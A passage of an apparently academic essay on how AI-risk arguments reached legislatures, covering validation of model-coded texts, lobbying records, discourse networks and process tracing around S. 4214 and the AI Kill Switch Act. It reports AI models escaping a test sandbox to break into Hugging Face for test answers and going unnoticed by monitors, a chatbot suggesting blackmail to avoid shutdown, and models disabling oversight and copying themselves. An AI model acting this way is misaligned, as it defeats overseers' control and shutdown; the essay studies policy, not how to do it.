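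Even fairly accurate labels can lead to a wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Labels from the best models led to a different conclusion from the human labels about 31 percent of the time. For 94 percent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt did show a significant difference. A researcher who tried enough prompts could therefore get labels that wrongly suggest Congress took up arguments from LessWrong.

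These findings are compatible with those of Nakamura and colleagues, who measured agreement on individual texts and used newer models. A model can agree with people on most texts and still make more errors in one group than in the other, which is enough to create a false difference between the groups. Models newer than those Baumann and colleagues tested will probably make fewer errors, but researchers can't assume that the remaining errors will be spread evenly between groups.

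Hand-coded texts offer some protection against false differences. Using 100 human labels and no model labels, Baumann and colleagues found false differences only about 10 percent of the time. When they mixed human and model labels without correction, the rate was 30 to 40 percent. Statistical corrections also reduced false differences, but made the researchers miss many more real ones.

### A validation procedure

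The following steps combine these checks for someone tracing an argument into a legislature.

1. **Test the codebook on people.** Once two coders have settled their disagreements and revised the rules, someone who missed the discussion codes new passages using only the written text. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a codebook on how politicians claim credit for European summits. Its original, trained coders reached an alpha of 0.78, but outsiders using the published rules reached only about 0.43.

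2. **Choose the models, prompts and comparisons before seeing any results.** Each prompt should ask about one premise and call it by a code such as IC3. A model that recognizes "instrumental convergence" may fill in premises from what it already knows of Bostrom's argument. Tai and Li check for this by replacing category names with meaningless codes and comparing the results.

3. **Practise on difficult passages.** These should include denials like C, neutral remarks like D and warnings about misuse. For each recurring error, Tai and Li read five to ten cases and decide whether the model misapplied a clear rule, the rule was unclear or the human label was wrong. They rewrite a rule only when most of those cases reveal the same repairable fault in it.

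4. **Measure errors on fresh passages.** Sensitivity and specificity need separate estimates for forum posts, hearings and bills, and for each period being compared. One overall figure can hide lopsided errors. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model found 92 percent of political conversations but also labelled 21 percent of non-political ones as political.

5. **Use several prompts and at least two models.** People should review every passage on which the answers differ, plus a sample of the unanimous ones. Models are not independent witnesses, as *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) stresses, so they can all make the same mistake.

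6. **For a rare argument, read every flagged passage and sample the rest.** If the argument is too common for that, correct the count separately for each group. The researchers behind *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels, because their correction methods became unstable with fewer.

7. **Report a range.** Nakamura and colleagues count ambiguous texts first as all negative and then as all positive. If 80 passages clearly make the argument and another 20 might, the result is 80 to 100. If a difference between two groups changes direction under one of the prompts chosen in step 2, the researcher should treat it as unresolved.

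## Identifying who carried the argument

Matching passages in two documents, whether copied or reworded, don't show who took the argument from one to the other. A carrier is a person or organization that passes an argument on, such as a witness, lobbyist, donor or senator's aide.

### Witnesses and citations

Witness lists are a good starting point because they include names, dates and audiences. They are most useful when a legislator repeats a witness's argument and names the witness. Transformer reported that at the June 2025 House hearing, Representative Tokuda told Beall his testimony made clear that artificial superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats".

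Researchers should also record whom each witness worked for at the time. FAS's *Mark Beall, Jr* describes Beall as both a former Pentagon AI policy director and the head of the AI Policy Network's dealings with Congress. Coders who listed him only as a former official would miss his tie to an advocacy group. A witness may also make different arguments to different audiences. At another meeting with lawmakers, Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge in AI, according to a news report on Rep. Min's office website.

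Private meetings don't appear on witness lists, although some become public in other ways. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* named three people due to address senators on 16 September 2026: the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra. But when Sanders met technology executives in California in February 2026, he and Representative Ro Khanna declined to name them, according to *‘Slow this thing down’*, an article republished by Sanders's office.

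Citations can help identify people who carried an argument but never testified. Overton, a commercial database, collects policy documents from governments, think tanks and international bodies and links them to the research they cite. It can quickly find a parliamentary report that cites Bostrom, for example. It is much less useful for speeches and bills, which seldom have reference lists. Forum posts are also hard to match because they lack the standard identifiers that journals assign. Since Overton counts think-tank papers as policy documents, a long list of citations may only reflect advocacy groups citing each other. Each citing passage also has to be read, because it may reject the cited work.

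### Lobbying records and funded staff

Lobbying disclosures can show that a group was promoting an argument at a particular time. The lobbying firm Skyline Capitol took on the AI Policy Network as a client in April 2025, ten weeks before Beall testified. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" among its issues. One of its three lobbyists, Chris Stewart, was a member of the House until 2023.

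A *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first three months of 2026 repeats that phrase and lists the same three lobbyists, so it almost certainly comes from the AI Policy Network. It adds three more people, and all six had worked in Congress. One of the bills they lobbied on was S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and one of the six, Ethan Saxon, had been Blumenthal's deputy chief of staff. The report is evidence that the group had well-connected people, but it covers a period that began three months after the bill was introduced, so it is not evidence that any of them supplied wording.

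Researchers can also search the filings for a phrase. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted the lobbyists whose filings mentioned data centers and found 68 in 2022 and more than 400 in 2025. Such a count measures interest in a subject but doesn't show which side the lobbyists were on.

Staff fellowships place an expert in a public office while an outside funder pays the salary. A Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

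*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) gives one example. Open Philanthropy's program placed a fellow, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's AI forums. The paper concludes that this "demonstrates direct institutional influence channels". It does demonstrate a channel, but Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he could well have led the forums without a fellow. To show that Katz carried an argument, a researcher would need Katz's memos, drafts or suggestions for witnesses, and a record of Heinrich's views before Katz arrived.

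### Sixteen items in S. 4214

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. The bill would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on subjects including electricity prices, workers' share of the gains, and federal approval of AI products before release. Its findings consist of two lists. The first names ten people as experts and industry leaders who "have warned about catastrophic consequences". The second names six people or groups who, according to the bill, called for regulation or pauses.

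The table shows whether each item appeals to authority, makes a prediction, or gives a mechanism. An item appeals to authority if it relies on a statement by someone with standing. A prediction is a claim about what AI will or could do to people, and a mechanism is an explanation of how people could lose control of AI.

| Items | Authority | Prediction | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Bill Gates, Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) and Jim Farley (Ford) on jobs | Yes | AI will replace much or all human work | None |
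| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Yes | A revolution ten times bigger and faster than the industrial one | None |
| Larry Ellison (Oracle) | Yes | A surveillance state | None |
| Hinton | Yes | A "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes people out | None |
| Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg | No, only their companies' projects | None | None |
| Musk, Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman on slowing or regulating AI | Yes | None | None |
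| The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause | Yes | Replacement and loss of control, posed as questions | None |
| Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others on prohibiting superintelligence | Yes | None | None |

Only Hinton's item quantifies the risk of extinction, and no item explains how people would lose control. The word "because" appears only once in the two lists, in Ellison's remark about why people under constant surveillance would behave well. Six of the ten items on consequences are about work, including one on Amazon's reported plan to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. The bill also gives the net worth of five of the ten people, so those five serve both as authorities on AI and as examples of who stands to profit from it.

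Sanders had given more of the reasoning a month earlier, in a Senate speech on 25 February printed in the Congressional Record (2026). He made many of the same remarks about jobs, then said that Hinton and others had told him people could lose control of AI. He said this was because even the developers do not fully understand how AI makes decisions. He added that AI can already lie, cheat and blackmail, and will become far smarter. This partly explains how people could lose control, because they will struggle to correct a system they do not understand. It leaves out instrumental convergence, the argument for why the system would resist correction. The bill includes Hinton's percentage instead of Sanders's explanation.

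The speech is also the best evidence of who carried the argument to Sanders. It names Hinton and mentions researchers Sanders had met in California, but doesn't identify them.

Both open letters in the findings came from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded. The bill never names the institute, so searching the text for it would miss a carrier behind two of the sixteen items. A footnote in the 2023 letter documents a link to the research by listing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The bill quotes the letter at length and includes its call for a pause and its famous signatures, but omits the footnote and the works containing the reasoning.

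Sanders's office chose different signatories of the letter to name in its press release and in the bill. The press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), named Musk and two prominent AI scientists, Bengio and Russell. The bill's item on the letter names Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp. Anyone who counted only the names in the bill would conclude that entrepreneurs had carried the letter's argument.

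The extinction argument barely affects the bill's operative text. Future laws would have to ensure that AI products do not threaten privacy, civil rights, working families' health or "the future of humanity". The Energy Department's quarterly reports would cover water, noise, wages and eight other subjects, but not how AI models behave. Hassabis and Amodei had said they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined in. The bill reports those conditions accurately, but its moratorium would begin immediately, whatever other countries did. It would instead ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

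### From quotations to a network

A discourse network is a graph linking people or organizations to the claims they make in public. It starts as a matrix with people in rows and claims in columns. The example below uses only the statements that S. 4214 attributes to five people. A 1 means the person makes the claim.

| | AI will replace much human work | AI could wipe out humanity | Slow, pause or ban some AI development | Governments should regulate AI |
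|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Amodei | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinton | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To link two people, multiply their rows column by column and add up the results:

link(*i*, *j*) = Σ *a*(*i*, *k*) × *a*(*j*, *k*)

Here *a*(*i*, *k*) is the entry for person *i* and claim *k*. For Musk and Amodei the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, so they share two claims. Musk also shares one claim each with Gates, Altman and Hinton, and Amodei shares one each with Gates and Hinton. The other four pairs share none.

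People who make many claims will have more links, so researchers often divide the number of claims a pair shares by the number of distinct claims the two people make in total. Amodei and Gates then score 1/2, while Musk and Gates score 1/3, although both pairs share one claim.

The same calculation on the columns links claims that share supporters. The claims about loss of work and slowing AI down are linked through Musk and Amodei. The extinction claim is linked only to the one about slowing AI down, and only through Hinton, so it would disappear from the network without him.

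Musk has the most links, but this is weak evidence that he carried the argument, because Sanders's office chose the quotations and people can share a claim without having met. A second network, with links for meetings, jobs and funding, helps distinguish contact from agreement. Hinton would have a direct link to Sanders in it because Sanders described their conversation. Tegmark would too, because he spoke on a panel that Sanders hosted at the Capitol on 29 April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). But the panel took place a month after Sanders introduced S. 4214, so it cannot explain the bill's findings.

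Coders should record rejections of a claim separately from support for it, or critics and supporters will appear to agree. They should also code employees separately from their employers. Cappelletti reported that a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence when the two unveiled it in September. The engineer, Swante Scholz, said that he was not speaking for the company.

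### How advocacy groups reached legislators

ControlAI, the British group that Lord Hunt thanked, relied on private briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them with parliamentarians themselves. ControlAI asked them to support a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. More than 100 parliamentarians did so, although staff and MPs had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

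Like S. 4214, the statement relies on authority. It cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads, then asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" without explaining how. In private briefings, politicians heard reasoning that was missing from the text they signed. García Martínez recalls that parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer has programmed them to do so.

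In the forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza counts 125 supporters by May 2026 and compares the campaign favorably with eight others. About half the politicians who attended a meeting and were not already supporters then signed. This rate probably overstates how persuasive the briefings were, because people who agree to a meeting are likely to be more sympathetic than those who refuse. lgonza discloses belonging to a group that works with ControlAI. The post measures the campaign from December 2024, three months after the first briefings García Martínez describes. García Martínez gives some of the credit to other causes, such as public anger over sexualized deepfakes.

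An amendment from March 2026 is better evidence of influence on a legal text than the signatures are. According to lgonza, the MP Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency.

The group has since expanded abroad. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) credits the group's work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Miotti, who founded the group, testified there, as did Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger, who both joined Sanders's April panel. Warnings from the same few people in two countries shouldn't count as independent support for the argument.

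The Future of Life Institute worked more in public. Besides the open letters, it held a conference in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders spoke there on 15 September, as Roll Call noted, but he and Casar had announced their planned ban twelve days earlier. The institute also spent about $450,000 on lobbying up to March 2026, according to the total Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* gives from its filings. In the first half of 2026 alone, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams, although these sums cover every issue the companies lobbied on.

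The Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction, later supported specific legislation. InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks advocacy groups, lists the Center's political arm as a sponsor of California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, which would have required developers of large AI models to be able to shut them down. In California, unlike in Congress, a bill's sponsor can be an outside group that proposed the bill or helped develop it, so this kind of sponsorship is unusually direct evidence of who carried an argument. After the governor vetoed the bill, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024) promised to keep working on AI safety legislation.

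### Did industry or donors plant the argument?

Politico's investigation suggested that the funded fellows' focus on catastrophe could crowd out other concerns and benefit AI companies with ties to the fellows' backers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports a related accusation from political spending groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and others, that safety campaigners are seeking rules that would favor Anthropic. Two of the movement's largest donors, Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, calls the campaigners the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

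Donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But OpenAI and Anthropic cannot have invented the argument, because Omohundro and Bostrom published their papers before either company existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help AI companies, though he sees "a real risk" that many in the movement are "too cozy" with them.

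Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules for their own benefit, for example by backing requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. If companies had promoted the argument for this purpose, they would probably have welcomed bills built on it. But OpenAI opposed Senate Bill 1047 and warned that companies might leave California (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic objected to an early version that would have let the state's attorney general sue for negligence before any disaster happened. It later judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

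This opposition counts against the idea that companies wanted any law based on catastrophic risk, though it doesn't rule out that they want a mild one. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules built around requirements it says it already meets. At the same time, a political spending group funded by OpenAI's president was fighting state regulation. Companies also have far more access to governments than campaigners do. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The meeting records don't show which arguments the companies used.

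### Distraction and panic

Critics can call the argument a distraction without believing that anyone planted it. Loi and colleagues argue that talk of superintelligence suits companies because it threatens no current business. Either AI stays under control and profits continue, or it escapes and profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, they argue, companies can present themselves as responsible while avoiding blame for present harms. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) makes a broader criticism. It compares one text each from a group worried about extinction, an enthusiast for faster progress and critics of present harms, and finds that all three kinds of story can narrow the policies people consider. With so few texts, it shows how this could happen but not that it has.

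Swoboda and colleagues divide the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives who favor self-regulation dominate policy debates, leads companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future systems. The second is that these effects distract from real harms today. They reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that California and the Biden administration acted on present harms while the debate about extinction was growing. They also question the second premise, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others, but accept that some trade-offs are real. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute.

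Some evidence from Congress supports their reply. Few of the federal AI documents that Hung and colleagues classified mention AI pursuing its own goals, and S. 4214 devotes more of its findings to jobs than to extinction. But documents measure attention imperfectly. Merve Hickok, who heads a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money for the rival camps has polarized policymakers just as AI's effects on civil rights need more attention, and a count of bills could easily miss that polarization.

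Others see a technology panic, a wave of fear well beyond what the evidence supports. In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), Bender and Hanna treat Sanders's April panel as part of his "descent into doomerism". Alarm does draw attention to some campaigning. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video attracted little interest until its maker, Drew Spartz, replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. Sanders's remark that AI can "even blackmail" may come from the same experiment.

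An alarming title is a reason to check the original paper, but it doesn't make the experiment wrong. There is also little sign of mass panic about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among the AI concerns it asked about, below job losses and damage to relationships. Legislators also now have more concrete events to discuss. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's models coordinated a breakout in 2026 to reach the AI platform Hugging Face and then took over a German wiki for two months. Two outside researchers found the activity on the wiki by searching the internet, and no monitoring system caught it.

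## Testing whether the argument really took that route

The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Representative Ted Lieu's website is stamped 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Lieu, a Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after the disclosure. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Next Web nevertheless commented, "The timing is not a coincidence," and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) described the incident under the heading "The breach behind the bill".

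Neither the right order of events nor similar content is enough to establish influence. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) imagines sending his son out with $4 for milk that costs $5. The boy comes home without milk rather than robbing a bank, but Lieu argues that an AI agent fixed on its goal lacks that common sense. Thorstad had already used a bank robbery to argue that an agent may refuse a useful means to its goal. Nothing suggests that Lieu had read Thorstad, and robbing a bank is an obvious example of a bad way to get money.

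### Tests that a causal story can fail

Process tracing means testing a causal explanation of one case against the evidence that it and rival explanations predict. The researcher first breaks the explanation into links, each of which should leave its own evidence. If an argument from a forum persuaded a legislator to write a bill, someone in the legislator's office must have come across the argument before the drafting, taken it as a reason for the law and acted on it. The bill must also differ from what the office would have written without the argument.

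The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several tests in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), and two matter most here. An explanation must pass a **hoop test** to survive. In this case, the argument must have reached the office before the draft was finished, or it could not have shaped the draft. Passing proves little, since thousands of other posts and papers also existed by then. Passing a **smoking-gun test** nearly proves the explanation. A staff memo, dated before the draft, that quotes a LessWrong post and recommends a shutdown power would pass. Failing this test weakens the explanation only slightly, because staff rarely write down where they got an idea.

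The story that a forum persuaded the legislator has at least five rivals, and each predicts something different:

- **A shared event.** Forum writers and legislators react to the same news. Interest should then rise at about the same time in offices with no link to the forum.
- **Science fiction.** The legislator's machines should have traits from films, such as hatred of people.
- **Independent reasoning.** Anyone can work out that a machine can't finish its job once it is off. The legislator should then have a rough version of the argument, with home-made examples and without the researchers' vocabulary.
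- **Constituent pressure.** Letters, calls or polls on the subject should predate the draft.
- **An aim already held.** The legislator wanted the rule for other reasons and adopted the argument later. The proposal should then be older than the legislator's use of the argument.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same bill. An event might explain why the sponsors introduced it in a particular week but not why they wrote it. A researcher must therefore first decide whether to explain the bill's text, its date of introduction or the attention it received.

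### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

The Bayesian form of process tracing expresses the same tests as probabilities:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | story) / P(evidence | rival)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the story were true with how probable it would be if the rival story were true. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a forum argument shaped a bill. Every number in this table is invented for illustration.

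| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the argument shaped the bill | Chance if it did not | Probability of the story afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument was online before the draft | 100% | 90% | 11% |
| It was not online before the draft | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| A staff memo quotes the post | 30% | 1% | 77% |
| A full search finds no such memo | 70% | 99% | 7% |

The first two rows show a hoop test, in which only failure changes the probability much, and the last two show a smoking-gun test, in which only success does. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman caution in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017) that researchers cannot fix such probabilities precisely. The calculation still helps researchers choose which records to look for, since a document that is about equally likely under both stories isn't worth a long search.

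Researchers can multiply likelihood ratios only when each piece of evidence adds something new. The Next Web, Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* all connected the bill with the incident, and all three quoted Lieu's launch statement. If a researcher gave each report a ratio of 3 and multiplied them, an explanation that started at a probability of 10 percent would rise to 75 percent. Counting the statement once, with a ratio of 3, would raise it only to 25 percent.

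### What the 13 July stamp rules out

During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models left an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know which model was responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI discovered that its models were involved on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) published its first account the next day.

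| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts access to two Anthropic models |
| 18 June | Lieu and three other members ask the department to explain |
| 25 June | Moran introduces a bill on reporting AI incidents |
| 10–12 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 1:07 p.m. | Stamp on the posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
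| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce the bill |

The idea that the disclosure prompted the draft therefore fails a hoop test. The draft already contained the shutdown requirement, the emergency power, the penalties and a definition of loss of control. On 13 July not even OpenAI knew that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The idea could hold only if someone had privately leaked information about earlier events. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had seen models gain forbidden internet access in late May, so a leak was possible, but there is no sign that anyone told Lieu.

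Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* drew attention to the stamp on the draft, but its headline gets the order wrong. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill after the breach, and even the stamp is a day or more later than the first intrusion. The draft did come before the breach was disclosed, and that is the order that matters for whether legislators could have reacted to it.

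The bill's content also suggests that nobody wrote it with this incident in mind. The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies only to companies that offer their systems to others. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models left the test environment, but sponsors responding to the breach would have had good reason to remove that doubt. The introduced bill still contains the exclusion. The financial thresholds and maximum fines that Politico reported on 23 July also match the draft.

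The stamp does not show when drafting began. The footer has a file number followed by "13", and if that counts versions, the House drafting office had already revised the text up to a dozen times. The disclosure may still have had an effect after the date on the stamp, for example by persuading Lieu and Moran to introduce the bill sooner, but members also have an ordinary reason to introduce bills in late July, before the usual August break. An email sent to possible co-sponsors before 21 July with a planned introduction date would help distinguish the two explanations.

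The incident affected how the sponsors promoted the bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) used it as evidence that the danger was "no longer theoretical". On 6 August, Lieu told CNBC that continuing hacks made it urgent to pass the bill that year, according to an article reposted by his office (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, so the publicity had not yet changed the law.

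### The June directive as an earlier cause

The same announcement from Lieu's office named a second incident, which does fit the dates. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, received on 12 June, that barred foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Roll Call noted that the department lifted the controls later that month.

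Three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the effect a "global kill switch". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he argued that if the government meant to switch frontier models on and off, Congress would have to supply standards and a defined process. On 18 June, 25 days before the stamp, Lieu and three other members asked the Commerce Department about its legal authority and evidence, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

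Parts of the draft look like an answer to the directive. Lieu complained in August that officials had improvised with a trade law that gave them no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. The draft includes a series of milder measures, such as slowing a system or disabling one capability. It also requires the Homeland Security secretary to consult the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and it lets companies appeal to the secretary and then to a federal court.

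Still, the letter is weak evidence that the directive started the drafting. Lieu co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and would probably have signed the letter whether or not he already had a bill in progress. The signatories also worried about the precedent for government control, and their announcement did not ask for a new shutdown power. Someone could share that worry and still support such a power, because they wanted rules for one the government was already using.

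The directive does little to explain the draft's triggers for an emergency order. According to Anthropic, the government feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, which is a misuse problem. The draft's triggers mostly concern AI systems that resist shutdown, hide from monitors or pursue unintended goals. One of them, "subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism", closely resembles "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025. The research argument may therefore have reached Lieu's draft through an earlier bill, and the directive may have given him an opportunity to use it.

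### Windows, experts and slow spread

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that advocates often have a solution ready and wait for a policy window, a short period when a problem or a political change makes action possible. This is a reason to date the solution and the problem separately. If the solution came first, the problem gave advocates a chance to promote it but was not its source.

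California's Senate Bill 1047 had already proposed in 2024 that developers be required to be able to shut down their models, so the idea was old by June 2026. There is also direct evidence of a window, since Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that several legislators saw the Anthropic directive as an opening for Congress to reclaim authority over AI. Moran's separate bill on incident reporting, which LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) dates to 25 June, shows that he wanted one part of the later Act before the stamp, but not whether he wanted it before the directive.

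Peter Haas developed the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognized experts who agree on what causes a problem and want the same policy. He argued in a 1992 article in International Organization that officials turn to these networks when they are uncertain. If AI risk arguments reached a legislature this way, the experts' advice should predate the draft legislation, and offices that received the advice should have made different choices from similar offices that did not.

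The AI Policy Network, ControlAI and a representative of the Future of Life Institute all praised the Kill Switch Act in Lieu's announcement. The representative added that in controlled tests models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to avoid shutdown. No other part of the announcement cites such research findings. The endorsements show that the groups knew of the bill by 23 July, but a group can endorse a bill it did not help write.

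Carol Weiss described a slower route in *Research for Policy's Sake* (1977). Research seldom settles a particular decision, but its ideas spread over years through many channels, until officials take them for granted and can no longer say where they came from. On this account, a missing citation is not evidence against influence.

That makes the theory hard to refute, so a researcher needs a prediction that could fail. If the idea spread slowly, versions of it should appear in several unconnected offices before any one dramatic event. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the California bill are two earlier examples, but campaign groups worked on both, so they are not clearly unconnected. A stronger test would look for the idea in offices that none of those groups had contacted.

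### Films, constituents and Lieu's own reasoning

Science fiction was more prominent in the coverage than in the sponsors' case. Yona's article for the legal website FindLaw, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, opens with the *Terminator* films. Neither Lieu's announcement nor his August article mentions a film, and his article stresses that OpenAI's model had no malice and was "just trying to finish its homework", which is nearly the opposite of a machine that hates people. Films may still have made voters more receptive.

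The possibility that Lieu reached the argument independently is harder to dismiss. He has a computer science degree and had already experimented with an AI agent, giving it a new email account because he couldn't predict what it would do with his real one. He could have inferred from this experience, or from the July incident, that a system might do harm in pursuit of an innocent goal. But the article appeared a month after the stamp, so it is poor evidence of what he thought while the bill was being written.

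The sponsors also had a poll, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Such a poll shows that voters like the idea when a pollster describes it, but not that they had been asking for it. A telephone campaign, 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, cites the July incident and the bill's number, so it cannot have prompted the draft. The office's log of letters and calls from before 13 July would be a fairer test of constituent pressure.

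### The Sanders–Casar ban

Sanders and Casar used almost the same language about the incidents as Lieu did. Lieu's office had written that his bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". In September, Sanders's office wrote that the proposed superintelligence ban "addresses these recent events", citing cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The announcement came 44 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the bill followed 20 days later.

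The ban therefore passes the hoop test that the Kill Switch draft fails, and its content also fits. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and one of its two examples of such capabilities is conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. The announcement also quotes messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged, which the sponsors could not have quoted before the investigation.

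The incidents are a less convincing explanation for what Sanders wanted. Axios called his proposal for a pause a "renewed demand", and he had introduced the data center moratorium in March. That bill's findings already mentioned a call to prohibit superintelligence, so his office knew of the idea four months before the disclosure. The incidents could have persuaded him to adopt the ban or given him a better moment to announce it. A June draft with a pause but no ban, followed by an August draft that added one, would suggest that they persuaded him. An outline of the ban from before 21 July would suggest that they affected the timing instead. Axios also noted that OpenAI released a powerful new model, Astra, on the day of the announcement, which is another possible reason for the date.

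### What drafting records would settle

For the Kill Switch Act, the most useful document would be the first request from Lieu's office to the House drafting lawyers. If it is dated before 12 June, the directive did not start the project. If it is dated later, the directive could have started it, and a note in the request asking for an alternative to export controls would nearly prove that it did.

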